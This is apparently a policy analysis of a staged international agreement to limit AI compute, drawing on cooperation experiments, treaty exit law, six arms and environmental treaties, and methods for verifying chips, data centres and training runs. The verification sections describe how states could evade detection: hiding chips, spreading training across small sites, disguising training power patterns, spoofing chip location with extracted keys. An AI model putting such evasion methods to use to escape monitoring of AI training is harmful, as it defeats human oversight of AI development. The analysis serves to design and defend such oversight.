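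*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) compared the ratchet with more frequent negotiation in experiments and simulations. Frequent revision let people build trust at less risk, while the ratchet made them more cautious. This favours short stages, but it does not show whether they work because people can take smaller steps or because they can observe each other more often, since frequent revision allows both.

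The ratchet effect, which arises when a party's own early effort raises its later obligations, does not count against every fixed deadline either. If a treaty specifies in advance that each state must cut ten points a year, a state that cuts twelve in the first year does not owe more in the second. A staged agreement can produce the effect at each review, as in Harstad's climate models, unless the drafters fix the later cuts in advance.

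### Pledges, reviews and deposits

Reviews without penalties may raise pledges more than contributions. In a pledge-and-review experiment reported by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in 2016, groups set targets, members pledged contributions, and a review followed without any penalty. The review led people to announce higher targets and pledges but had little effect on what they gave. In a 2025 experiment by Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, decentralised voluntary agreements also did not reduce emissions in a simulated climate problem. Rising pledges at a review point are therefore poor evidence that a compute agreement is working, and inspectors would need to look at the chips.

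Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested deposits in 2013 by having members of an agreement pay a sum that they recovered only if they complied. They found that large enough deposits could secure compliance without a strong outside authority, which is consistent with the six-step example. In the laboratory, however, the experimenter held the deposits, while two rival states would still have to find a custodian they both trust.

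### The right to stop

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the most important right in a staged agreement, the right to decline the next step while leaving earlier steps in place. Players in the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Duffy and colleagues could always stop giving, whether or not the stakes rose, so the results cannot show how they would have behaved without that freedom.

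The closest design is in He and Zhu's *Real-time monitoring in a public-goods game* (2023), where a clock raised each player's contribution at regular intervals until the player chose to stop, with everyone watching. Contributions increased, while announcements alone had no such effect. The clock works like an agreement that continues by default and that a party must leave openly. The result shows that cooperation can increase even when players have a right to stop, but these players also took small steps and could observe one another well.

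Lippert and Tremewan (2021) studied an earlier point of exit. In their version of pledge-and-review, two players make pledges and then vote, and either can cancel the project. Neither has given anything up by then, so the power to cancel is a right to refuse entry. It resembles a government's choice at the end of the third stage of the MIRI sequence.

To test a reserved exit, experimenters could give pairs of players the same schedule of rising contributions and let either player stop openly after any step, without penalty in one treatment and with a fine in the other. Players in both treatments could also cheat during a step. The experiment would show whether a penalty-free exit makes people more willing to start, and whether a fine keeps them in or drives them to cheat. Testing calendar dates in place of completed steps would require a separate comparison. The registered design *Time-Based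 and Milestone-Based Feedback in Public Goods Provision* covers a small part of that question by varying whether people receive information at set times or when their group reaches a milestone, but it does not vary when their obligations fall due.

### From students to governments

Participants in these experiments earned modest sums, averaging about $3 in Beijing, enough for a day or two of meals on campus, and about $15 in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues. With only a few cents at stake, people may take chances on a stranger that a government would not take with its security. Higher stakes should make small first steps more attractive, but they also make later cheating more tempting.

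A student also decides alone, while a government has to persuade ministries, companies and voters. Officials may be better at foreseeing the last stage, but less free to respond to a rival's goodwill. The effects are therefore unlikely to be the same size in real negotiations. The experiments are more likely to be right that people are cautious when generosity will raise their future obligations, since a negotiator with more at stake has more reason to be cautious.

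The computers in these experiments also gave players accurate results immediately. Ye and colleagues told players only whether all four had given, but that information was always correct. If a state can hide chips, a successful early stage reassures its rival much less, because cheating may look the same as compliance.

The largest difference is that the games restore the balance of power after every round. A player who lost 14 points in one period of the Beijing experiment received 20 new ones in the next, so refusing to cooperate remained as effective as before. No player could use a gain from cheating to limit a partner's later choices, but a state that gained a lead in AI might be able to.

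## How arms and environmental treaties with stages, deadlines and exits have fared

Unlike a student in an experiment, a government can use what it gains by cheating to weaken its partner for years. Governments have still signed treaties limiting warships, missiles, poison gas and industrial chemicals, and some have lasted for decades. The record includes staged agreements, agreements with deadlines, several kinds of exit, and disputes over treaties with no provision for leaving.

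### When a treaty has no exit clause

The default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, make it hard to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Article 56 makes one exception, where the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

The Vienna Convention's rule that a treaty's nature may imply a right to withdraw is a compromise. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes a disagreement between two of the lawyers who prepared the Convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted a presumption against exit, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial agreements. Humphrey Waldock proposed two lists: states could leave treaties on trade or technical cooperation, while disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. A compute agreement could go on either list, so a government that wanted to leave would call it a chip trade agreement, and the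 other parties would call it a disarmament treaty.

Where Article 56 allows exit, a party must give twelve months' notice and stays bound until the notice runs out. After leaving, it remains responsible for earlier breaches. Article 68 lets a party revoke its notice before the notice takes effect, so a government can use notice as a bargaining move. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) mentions that the United States once gave notice that it would leave an air travel convention, obtained the changes it wanted in airlines' liability, and then revoked the notice.

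Article 62, the exception for an unforeseen change of circumstances, would probably do little to help a party to a compute agreement, because a government that signs now could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen better algorithms. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) add in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid in practice.

Article 60 looks more useful, since it lets the victim of a serious breach suspend or end a two-party treaty, as a country facing a breakout would need to do. But except in cases of special urgency, the victim must first notify the other side and allow three months for objections. Three months is a large part of the response windows in Gan's model, so drafters would do better to write into the agreement a right to suspend or end it immediately.

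North Korea has twice tested how far exit rules can hold a state to a treaty. In 1997 it tried to leave a human rights covenant that has no exit clause. The United Nations refused to accept the withdrawal, and North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant in 2000. In 2003 it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does have an exit clause. Many other members do not recognise that withdrawal, as Finke notes, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

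### How common exit clauses are, and how often states use them

Most drafters write an exit clause rather than rely on the default rules. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties. Helfer reports that 60% of them contained an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Notice periods, where required, were most often twelve or six months. A large majority of the sampled agreements were between two states, which may affect the result. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90% of them.

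The clauses also differ in when a party can leave. Some allow it at any time, some only after a fixed number of years, some only on one particular occasion, and some only at fixed intervals. The last type is closest to a reserved exit at a review point, although the exit opens on a set date rather than when a stage is completed.

Many agreements expire. Helfer cites a 2005 study of 146 treaties in which two-thirds had a finite duration, including nearly 80% of the economic agreements and 44% of the human rights agreements.

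Helfer used records from the UN and other international organisations to count how often states leave multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2004 states withdrew 1,547 times and ratified 32,021 times, or about five withdrawals for every hundred ratifications. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members through withdrawal, so withdrawals cluster in a few treaties that several states have left. Withdrawals are also more common from older treaties, and 14% of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one member.

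Many of these withdrawals have no political importance. For example, a state that ratifies an updated labour convention may automatically leave the old one. But the count also omits some events that would matter for a compute agreement. Helfer excluded threats to leave and notices that a government later took back. He also excluded two-party treaties, which states leave much more often and which end when one party leaves. The 3.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to a treaty between the United States and China.

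### Why the samples cannot show what exit clauses do

Helfer's count cannot show whether treaties with an exit clause last longer than treaties without one, because it leaves out the latter. Even a count that included them would be misleading, since states choose the clause to fit the problem.

There is good evidence that states fit a treaty's duration and exit terms to the problems they expect. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found in a random sample of agreements that states choose a finite duration more often when the future is more uncertain. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a later finding by Koremenos that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when members would be tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods before anyone may leave when members might be tempted to abandon their own earlier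 policy. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to grow stronger will often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins.

Comparing how often treaties with and without exit clauses collapse can mislead. Suppose half of 200 treaties cover risky subjects and half cover stable ones. An exit clause makes collapse less likely for both kinds, but drafters put it mostly into the risky treaties. Treaties with exit clauses could then collapse more often overall, even though the clause helps.

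| | Collapses with an exit clause | Collapses without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky subjects** | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| **Stable subjects** | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| **All treaties** | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Read alone, the last row makes exit clauses appear to nearly double the risk of collapse. If drafters instead allowed exit only where they expected nobody to use it, the clauses would look better than they are.

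A second problem is that samples of signed treaties omit any agreement that governments refused to conclude because it had no exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why a withdrawal clause with a long notice period should attract members. The clause lets a state leave if conditions change or other members leave, and it protects the state from sudden exits by its partners.

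The six cases below show in more detail what happened between signing and collapse. Three had fixed dates, two had reciprocal stages, and one allowed exit only on a set date.

| Agreement | Schedule | Terms of exit | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Destroy all missiles of the banned types within three years | Six months' notice, in extraordinary events | Inspections until 2001 | Missiles destroyed on time; treaty ended in 2019 |
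| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | Destroy stocks by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension | 90 days' notice, in extraordinary events | Inspectors at the destruction plants | Largest holders missed both dates; declared stocks gone by 2023 |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Dated cuts, which members can adjust | One year's notice, after a four-year wait | Members' reports and measurements of the air | Members brought the dates forward; nobody has left |
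| **Agreed Framework, 1994** | North Korean steps tied to progress on two new reactors | No exit clause | Inspectors at the closed sites | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| **Iran nuclear deal, 2015** | Sanctions relief after the first verified cuts; later limits expire on set dates | No general exit clause, but a snapback of UN sanctions | Continuous monitoring and inspections | United States left in 2018; snapback in 2025 |
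| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Scrap surplus battleships; build almost no new ones for ten years | Two years' notice, ending the treaty at the end of 1936 at the earliest | Exchange of ship data, no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934; treaty ended in 1936 |

### Three treaties with fixed dates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From June 1988, the two countries had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest, with equal interim ceilings for both. They destroyed 2,692 missiles on time, 1,846 of them Soviet.

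The treaty set no penalty for missing a date, so by the logic of the six-step example, each side should have been tempted to keep its last missiles. Inspections and other arms talks probably discouraged this. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared sites at short notice and monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country, so a side that stopped destroying its missiles would have been caught while the other still had some. Cheating would also have put at risk the larger cuts in long-range weapons that both governments were negotiating.

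Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, but its ban on missiles continued. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Obama administration stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. It accused Russia of violating the treaty and also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles.

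The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's elimination schedule was complete by 1991, so it did not decide the treaty's fate. An alleged Russian breach gave the United States a reason to leave, but the change of government in Washington determined when it left. The exit clause, which mattered little, required extraordinary events that threatened the country's supreme interests. Some draft AI agreements have borrowed this wording. Helfer points out that such clauses let the departing state judge whether these events have occurred. The United States had invoked the same wording when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

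The INF Treaty combined a deadline for destroying missiles with a lasting ban on new ones, and the two needed different kinds of checking. Inspectors can confirm once that a country has destroyed a missile, but they have to keep looking for new ones. Similarly, under an agreement with a deadline for disabling chips, inspectors could confirm once that a chip had been disabled but would have to keep looking for new chips.

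The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their stocks, with interim targets of 1% after three years, 20% after five and 45% after seven. Members could therefore leave more than half of their most dangerous weapons until the last three years. The required cuts grew at each stage, whereas in Lockwood and Thomas's model they should shrink when nobody can enforce the final step.

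Russia missed even the Chemical Weapons Convention's target of destroying 1% of its stocks. Russia and the United States, which together held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks, obtained the longest extension of the final deadline that the Convention allowed, to April 2012, and both missed it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, by which time members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

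In 2011 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided, over Iran's objection, that countries behind schedule in destroying their stocks should continue under dated plans, with regular reports and visits. They could do this without imposing a penalty because the reasons for the delay were clear and inspectors at the destruction plants could confirm that stocks were shrinking. Russia lacked money, and American communities had fought plans to burn the weapons near their homes. No country withdrew, although the treaty required only 90 days' notice.

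Verification therefore mattered more to this outcome than the deadlines did, because it let members tell whether a country was cheating or just late. Old chemical shells also had little military value, so a country gained almost nothing by destroying them late. A government that was late in disabling its chips could train models on them in the meantime, so its rivals would be less patient.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's success covers only declared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and by mid-2014 it had handed over the chemicals it had declared. International investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

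The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

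The Montreal Protocol makes it fairly easy to change its phase-out dates. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Members can then adjust the dates for chemicals already on the list, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the new dates bind even those who voted against them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The treaty therefore combines fixed dates with regular reviews, but members review the dates, not whether to stay in the treaty.

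Any member could have left with a year's notice after an initial four-year wait, and none did. The Protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, and a fund pays for much of the switch away from those chemicals in developing countries. A member that left would face the trade restrictions, and a developing country would also lose the funding. In the six-step example, a continuing benefit of this kind was one way to give parties a reason to carry out the last step.

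Companies also found substitutes faster than many had expected, partly because they knew from the fixed date when they would have customers. Each further cut then became easier to accept. Cuts in compute may instead become harder to accept, since a chip held back becomes more valuable as AI becomes more useful.

Some members still broke the rules. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and stopped producing CFCs in 2000, with foreign funding. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. Instruments far from the source detected the cheating because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, but a hidden training run releases nothing comparable.

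### Two deals built from reciprocal stages

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to organise the construction of two modern power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea's later steps depended on progress on the reactors. Once a significant part of the project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, it had to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

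The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea set a non-binding target date of 2003 for the reactors. Two weeks after the signing, the Republican Party won control of the US Congress, and many of its members opposed the deal. Oil deliveries often arrived late. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when the project should have been almost finished. North Korea's hardest steps depended on progress in that construction, so it never reached the stage at which it would have had to account for its past nuclear activities.

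Meanwhile North Korea had begun to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. In October 2002 the George W. Bush administration, which was much more sceptical of the deal than its predecessor, confronted North Korea with the evidence. The oil shipments stopped, and within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors.

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea failed in the way critics of stages fear, with each side waiting for the other and neither reaching the serious obligations. A binding date for the reactors might have helped, but only if Congress had paid for them. Verification was good at the closed plutonium sites, where inspectors were present, but it missed the enrichment programme elsewhere. The change of US administration affected how the deal ended, but North Korea had begun cheating earlier, so a different president might only have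 delayed the collapse. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than many of its critics expected.

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers and the European Union in July 2015 avoided some of these weaknesses. Iran had to complete its main cuts before the other parties lifted sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the other parties lifted sanctions the same day. Iran wanted relief quickly, so it had a strong reason to finish this stage, and it did so within about three months of the deal taking effect.

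After that opening exchange, the Iran nuclear deal followed a fixed schedule. Some limits on enrichment would expire after ten years and others after fifteen, regardless of Iran's intentions by then. Opponents in the United States made this one of their main objections.

In May 2018 the Trump administration left the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to exceed them step by step. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, to make several bombs if enriched further. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

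Under the snapback rule in the Iran nuclear deal, any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. When the United States tried to use the rule in 2020, most Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, less than two months before the rule expired, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful.

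The snapback procedure worked as written, but it did not restore the limits. Iran had already lost much of the benefit of the deal in 2018, so UN sanctions could take away relatively little more. The rule was also one-sided, because it threatened Iran with renewed sanctions for noncompliance while the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving. In a compute agreement between equals, snapback would have to penalize whichever side left or cheated.

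Of the six cases, the Iran nuclear deal is the clearest in which a change of government decided the outcome. The United States left even though verification showed that Iran was complying and the deal had no general exit clause. A new president could end American participation by himself because the deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and the US Senate had never approved it.

### An exit reserved for a date, and a fixed end

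After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of the ships they had or were building, and to start almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty set the permitted tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

No party could lawfully leave the Washington Naval Treaty before the end of 1936, and the treaty would continue after that unless a party ended it with two years' notice. Notice from any one party would end the treaty for all five and require them to meet within a year. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

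Japan left the treaty because control of its policy had changed well beforehand, and the exit clause determined only when and how it left. Many naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. Their faction gained influence after a further naval treaty in 1930, and in 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister. A later exit date might have kept Japan formally bound for longer, but a government that wanted parity would probably have demanded it or cheated.

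Verification was weak by modern standards. The parties exchanged data on new ships and relied on naval attachés and newspapers for the rest. This worked well enough for battleships, which take years to build in a shipyard, but less well for cruisers, some of which secretly exceeded the agreed weight. Competition also moved to the ships that the treaty limited least. Finke still counts the treaty as a relative success.

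Slow construction also made the notice period safer, because a country that waited for the treaty to end could still respond in time. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and completed it in December 1941. The United States began its first new battleship in October 1937 and had it in service by April 1941. A large data centre may take only four to twelve months to build, so two years of notice would hold back the remaining parties for far longer than a rival needs to build one.

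New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that a treaty with a fixed end date can expire before a replacement is ready. It came into force in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by no more than five. Both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, and they extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

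The Washington treaty's limits continued unless a party acted, so Japan had to end them openly. New START had a fixed end date and could not be extended again after 2021. To keep the limits, the United States and Russia would have needed a new treaty, during the war in Ukraine and with inspections suspended. The fixed end date did not cause the hostility between them, but it meant that the limits would lapse if they could not negotiate, without either having to announce that it was leaving.

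### Reading the cases together

Four of the six agreements ended, each after a new government or faction had gained power in one of the countries. Written exit terms explain much less. Two of the agreements that ended had no exit clause, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has a very permissive one that no country has used. A new government that no longer wants a compute agreement may therefore endanger it more than a right to leave does.

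A waiting period can outlast such a government. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the rules on waiting and notice kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined 107 days later, but Trump took it out again in his second term, when the initial three-year waiting period no longer applied. A country whose rival was breaking out of an agreement also could not wait three years to respond.

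All three dated treaties achieved most of the destruction or reduction they required, though some members were late, while neither staged deal was completed. These results seem to favour dates, but governments chose stages where they trusted each other least, just as drafters put exit clauses into risky treaties. Nearly every country had a reason to protect the ozone layer, and chemical weapons were largely obsolete, whereas North Korea and Iran were being asked to give up a route to nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty is better evidence for dates, since its parties were rivals and the missiles were valuable, but it is only one treaty, from a time when Soviet policy was changing fast.

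The selection is also biased because it includes only famous agreements that took effect, so it cannot show how many others failed because governments disliked the exit terms. It also omits two equally famous treaties that would change the overall pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a fixed term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so a fixed term does not always lead to expiry. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and lets a member leave with three months' notice. Nobody has left, but Finke notes that the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation, so a treaty can keep all its members even while one of them is cheating.

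Comparisons within a single agreement are less open to this bias, because every part of it had the same parties and went through the same political break. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea restarted its small frozen reactor within months. It never finished the two larger ones, whose sites had decayed after construction stopped in 1994. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran brought centrifuges back out of storage, but the reactor whose core it had filled with concrete never ran. In both countries, the limits that took longest to undo protected the other side longest. For a compute agreement, this is a reason to stop building data centres and chip factories early rather than rely on keeping chips in sealed storage.

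## What inspectors could verify at each stage

Inspectors could see that Iran had filled its reactor core with concrete, but most of what a compute agreement would limit is harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into finding undeclared chips, bringing each new chip under monitoring, and making sure that monitored chips keep to the rules. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits tighten. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Some simpler checks are possible now.

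### Declaring data centres

A declaration would list where each data centre is, how much power it draws and which chips it holds. If governments let them in, inspectors could start at once by counting the chips and installing cameras, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Outsiders can check part of a declaration without entering any site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that it searched only for large data centres. A government that left one of these out of its declaration would soon be asked about it.

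Inspectors could still overlook a hidden room in a declared building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a site's design and visiting it during construction, but this works only for new buildings. There is little technical dispute about this stage. Governments are more likely to object that a list of data centres could help an attacker choose targets.

### Counting chips against supply records

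Because the supply chain is narrow, inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number in declared data centres. They would also watch the gates of each data centre to keep the count accurate. Scher and Thiergart rate gate monitoring as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to prepare.

Chips already sold are the weak point in verification. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million, or 5%, would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that one available method provides little information about chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

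Chips could report their location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time its reply, which limits how far away it can be. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a state, and owners could decline the software update this method requires.

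Suppose a state declares 10 million chips, and inspectors can reconcile them with supply records only to within 1.5%, the share that Plan A estimates would escape them. As many as 150,000 chips could then be unaccounted for. If the agreement reduces the number of chips the state may use, 150,000 chips would equal a larger share of the permitted number.

| Chips the state may use | 150,000 as a share of permitted chips | Chips that could be missing if the share stayed at 1.5% |
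|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 5 million | 3% | 75,000 |
| 1 million | 15% | 15,000 |
| 500,000 | 30% | 7,500 |

The cuts apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so any hidden stock stays the same size. At the start, 150,000 hidden chips would add little to the state's programme. After the last cut, they would give it 30% more compute than a rival that kept to the same limit. To hold the risk constant, inspectors would then have to account for all but 7,500 of the original chips, a count 20 times as accurate as their first. An agreement that makes deep cuts therefore needs better records before each cut.

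Inspectors cannot account for 150,000 chips, but this does not prove cheating. Some of the chips may have failed, and others may appear twice in the records. If inspectors can stop more chips from being hidden, any chips already hidden will slowly lose value as they age.

### Detecting undeclared sites

Inspectors can identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below.

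How much this matters depends on the ceiling for training runs, which the compared proposals set anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach different ceilings, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
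| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could in a month exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would only need to look for very large sites, which are hard to hide. A low ceiling chosen for safety is therefore much harder to verify.

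A violator could also link several small sites. The 150,000 missing chips in the example would fill 150 sites of 1,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of about 5,000 chips that train one model together, which is why they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

Large sites may also escape detection if a state tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre needs researchers, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. They expect whistleblowers because they think governments would sign such an agreement only amid widespread concern about AI. Insiders seem less certain to come forward in a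 country where whistleblowers face prison.

No one knows whether or when methods for finding small sites will be ready. Waiting may make the search harder, since better algorithms let smaller sites do dangerous work. But if inspectors can control all new chips, they need to find the old ones only once, which is a good reason to begin searching in the first stage.

### Checking that a site runs models and does not train them

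Under an agreement that permits running existing models but restricts training new ones, inspectors have to tell the two activities apart. During training, the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use doesn't follow this regular pattern when the chips are serving many users at once.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. A full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the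 runs disguised this way, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

All the power readings in that study came from a computer model, and other work with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the detector. Even rare false alarms would add up. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, inspectors would face one every one to three days.

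Other teams have measured real chips, but on a small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified training on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, with 97% accuracy. After they strengthened the detector, it caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own activity counters on 93 training tasks, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report that this method's accuracy fell from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises. The method also relies on hardware that the operator controls.

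A party that cheats might also train only some of the time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) therefore recorded 23 hours of continuous readings, including runs that alternated training with ordinary use. The model had 168 million weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger. These detectors still need testing in working data centres.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to detect training from power use if a determined state tried to hide it. Later results are more encouraging but not conclusive. Scher and Thiergart preferred to make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside link only just fast enough to send text. This probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but better methods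 of training over slow links would make this limit less effective.

Inspectors may also want to know which model a site is running. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, can sign a statement that a given answer came from a given model. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could offer this within two to three years if a regulator required it. It is harder for one great power to check another than for a regulator to check a company, because a state has far more resources than a company to break into the chip.

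### Checking the size and content of a training run

An operator could prove that no run exceeded the ceiling by accounting for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes records that show each job's size without revealing its content. If the recorded jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity, the chips had no capacity left for a forbidden run.

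Inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of the operating time of a site with 10,000 H100s over a year, because the site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. They would also have to confirm that the site's records were accurate, for instance by repeating a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that would record everything that enters or leaves a cluster and would not need a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could check the operator's account against this raw record. The method does not cover undeclared clusters.

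Estimates differ on when all this could work. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of a rule-enforcing device in under two years, and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that using protected areas on AI chips to verify training still requires research. Harack and colleagues allow five years for a complete system, with special hardware in data centres and a shared facility for confidential checks, so if governments had started in 2026, they might have it in 2031.

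The content of a run is harder still to judge. Inspectors could use a trusted execution environment to confirm that they are testing the model the developer uses, but tests of what a model can do are at an early stage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run. Even a perfectly verified ceiling would not cover those gains.

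### How the schedule affects verification

In a staged agreement, the parties can delay a limit until inspectors are able to check it. They could declare data centres, count chips and search for old stock now, then add a training ceiling once the detectors have passed trials. Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation among the best practices in verification.

Inspections also help a government judge whether its rival is cheating, but how much it learns depends on how likely the inspectors were to detect cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors find nothing. If they would have caught 87% of cheats, the government should lower its estimate to about 12%. If they would have caught only 20%, its estimate should still be about 44%. A cheat would probably do its forbidden work outside its declared data centres, so a clean inspection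 of those sites is weak evidence of compliance.

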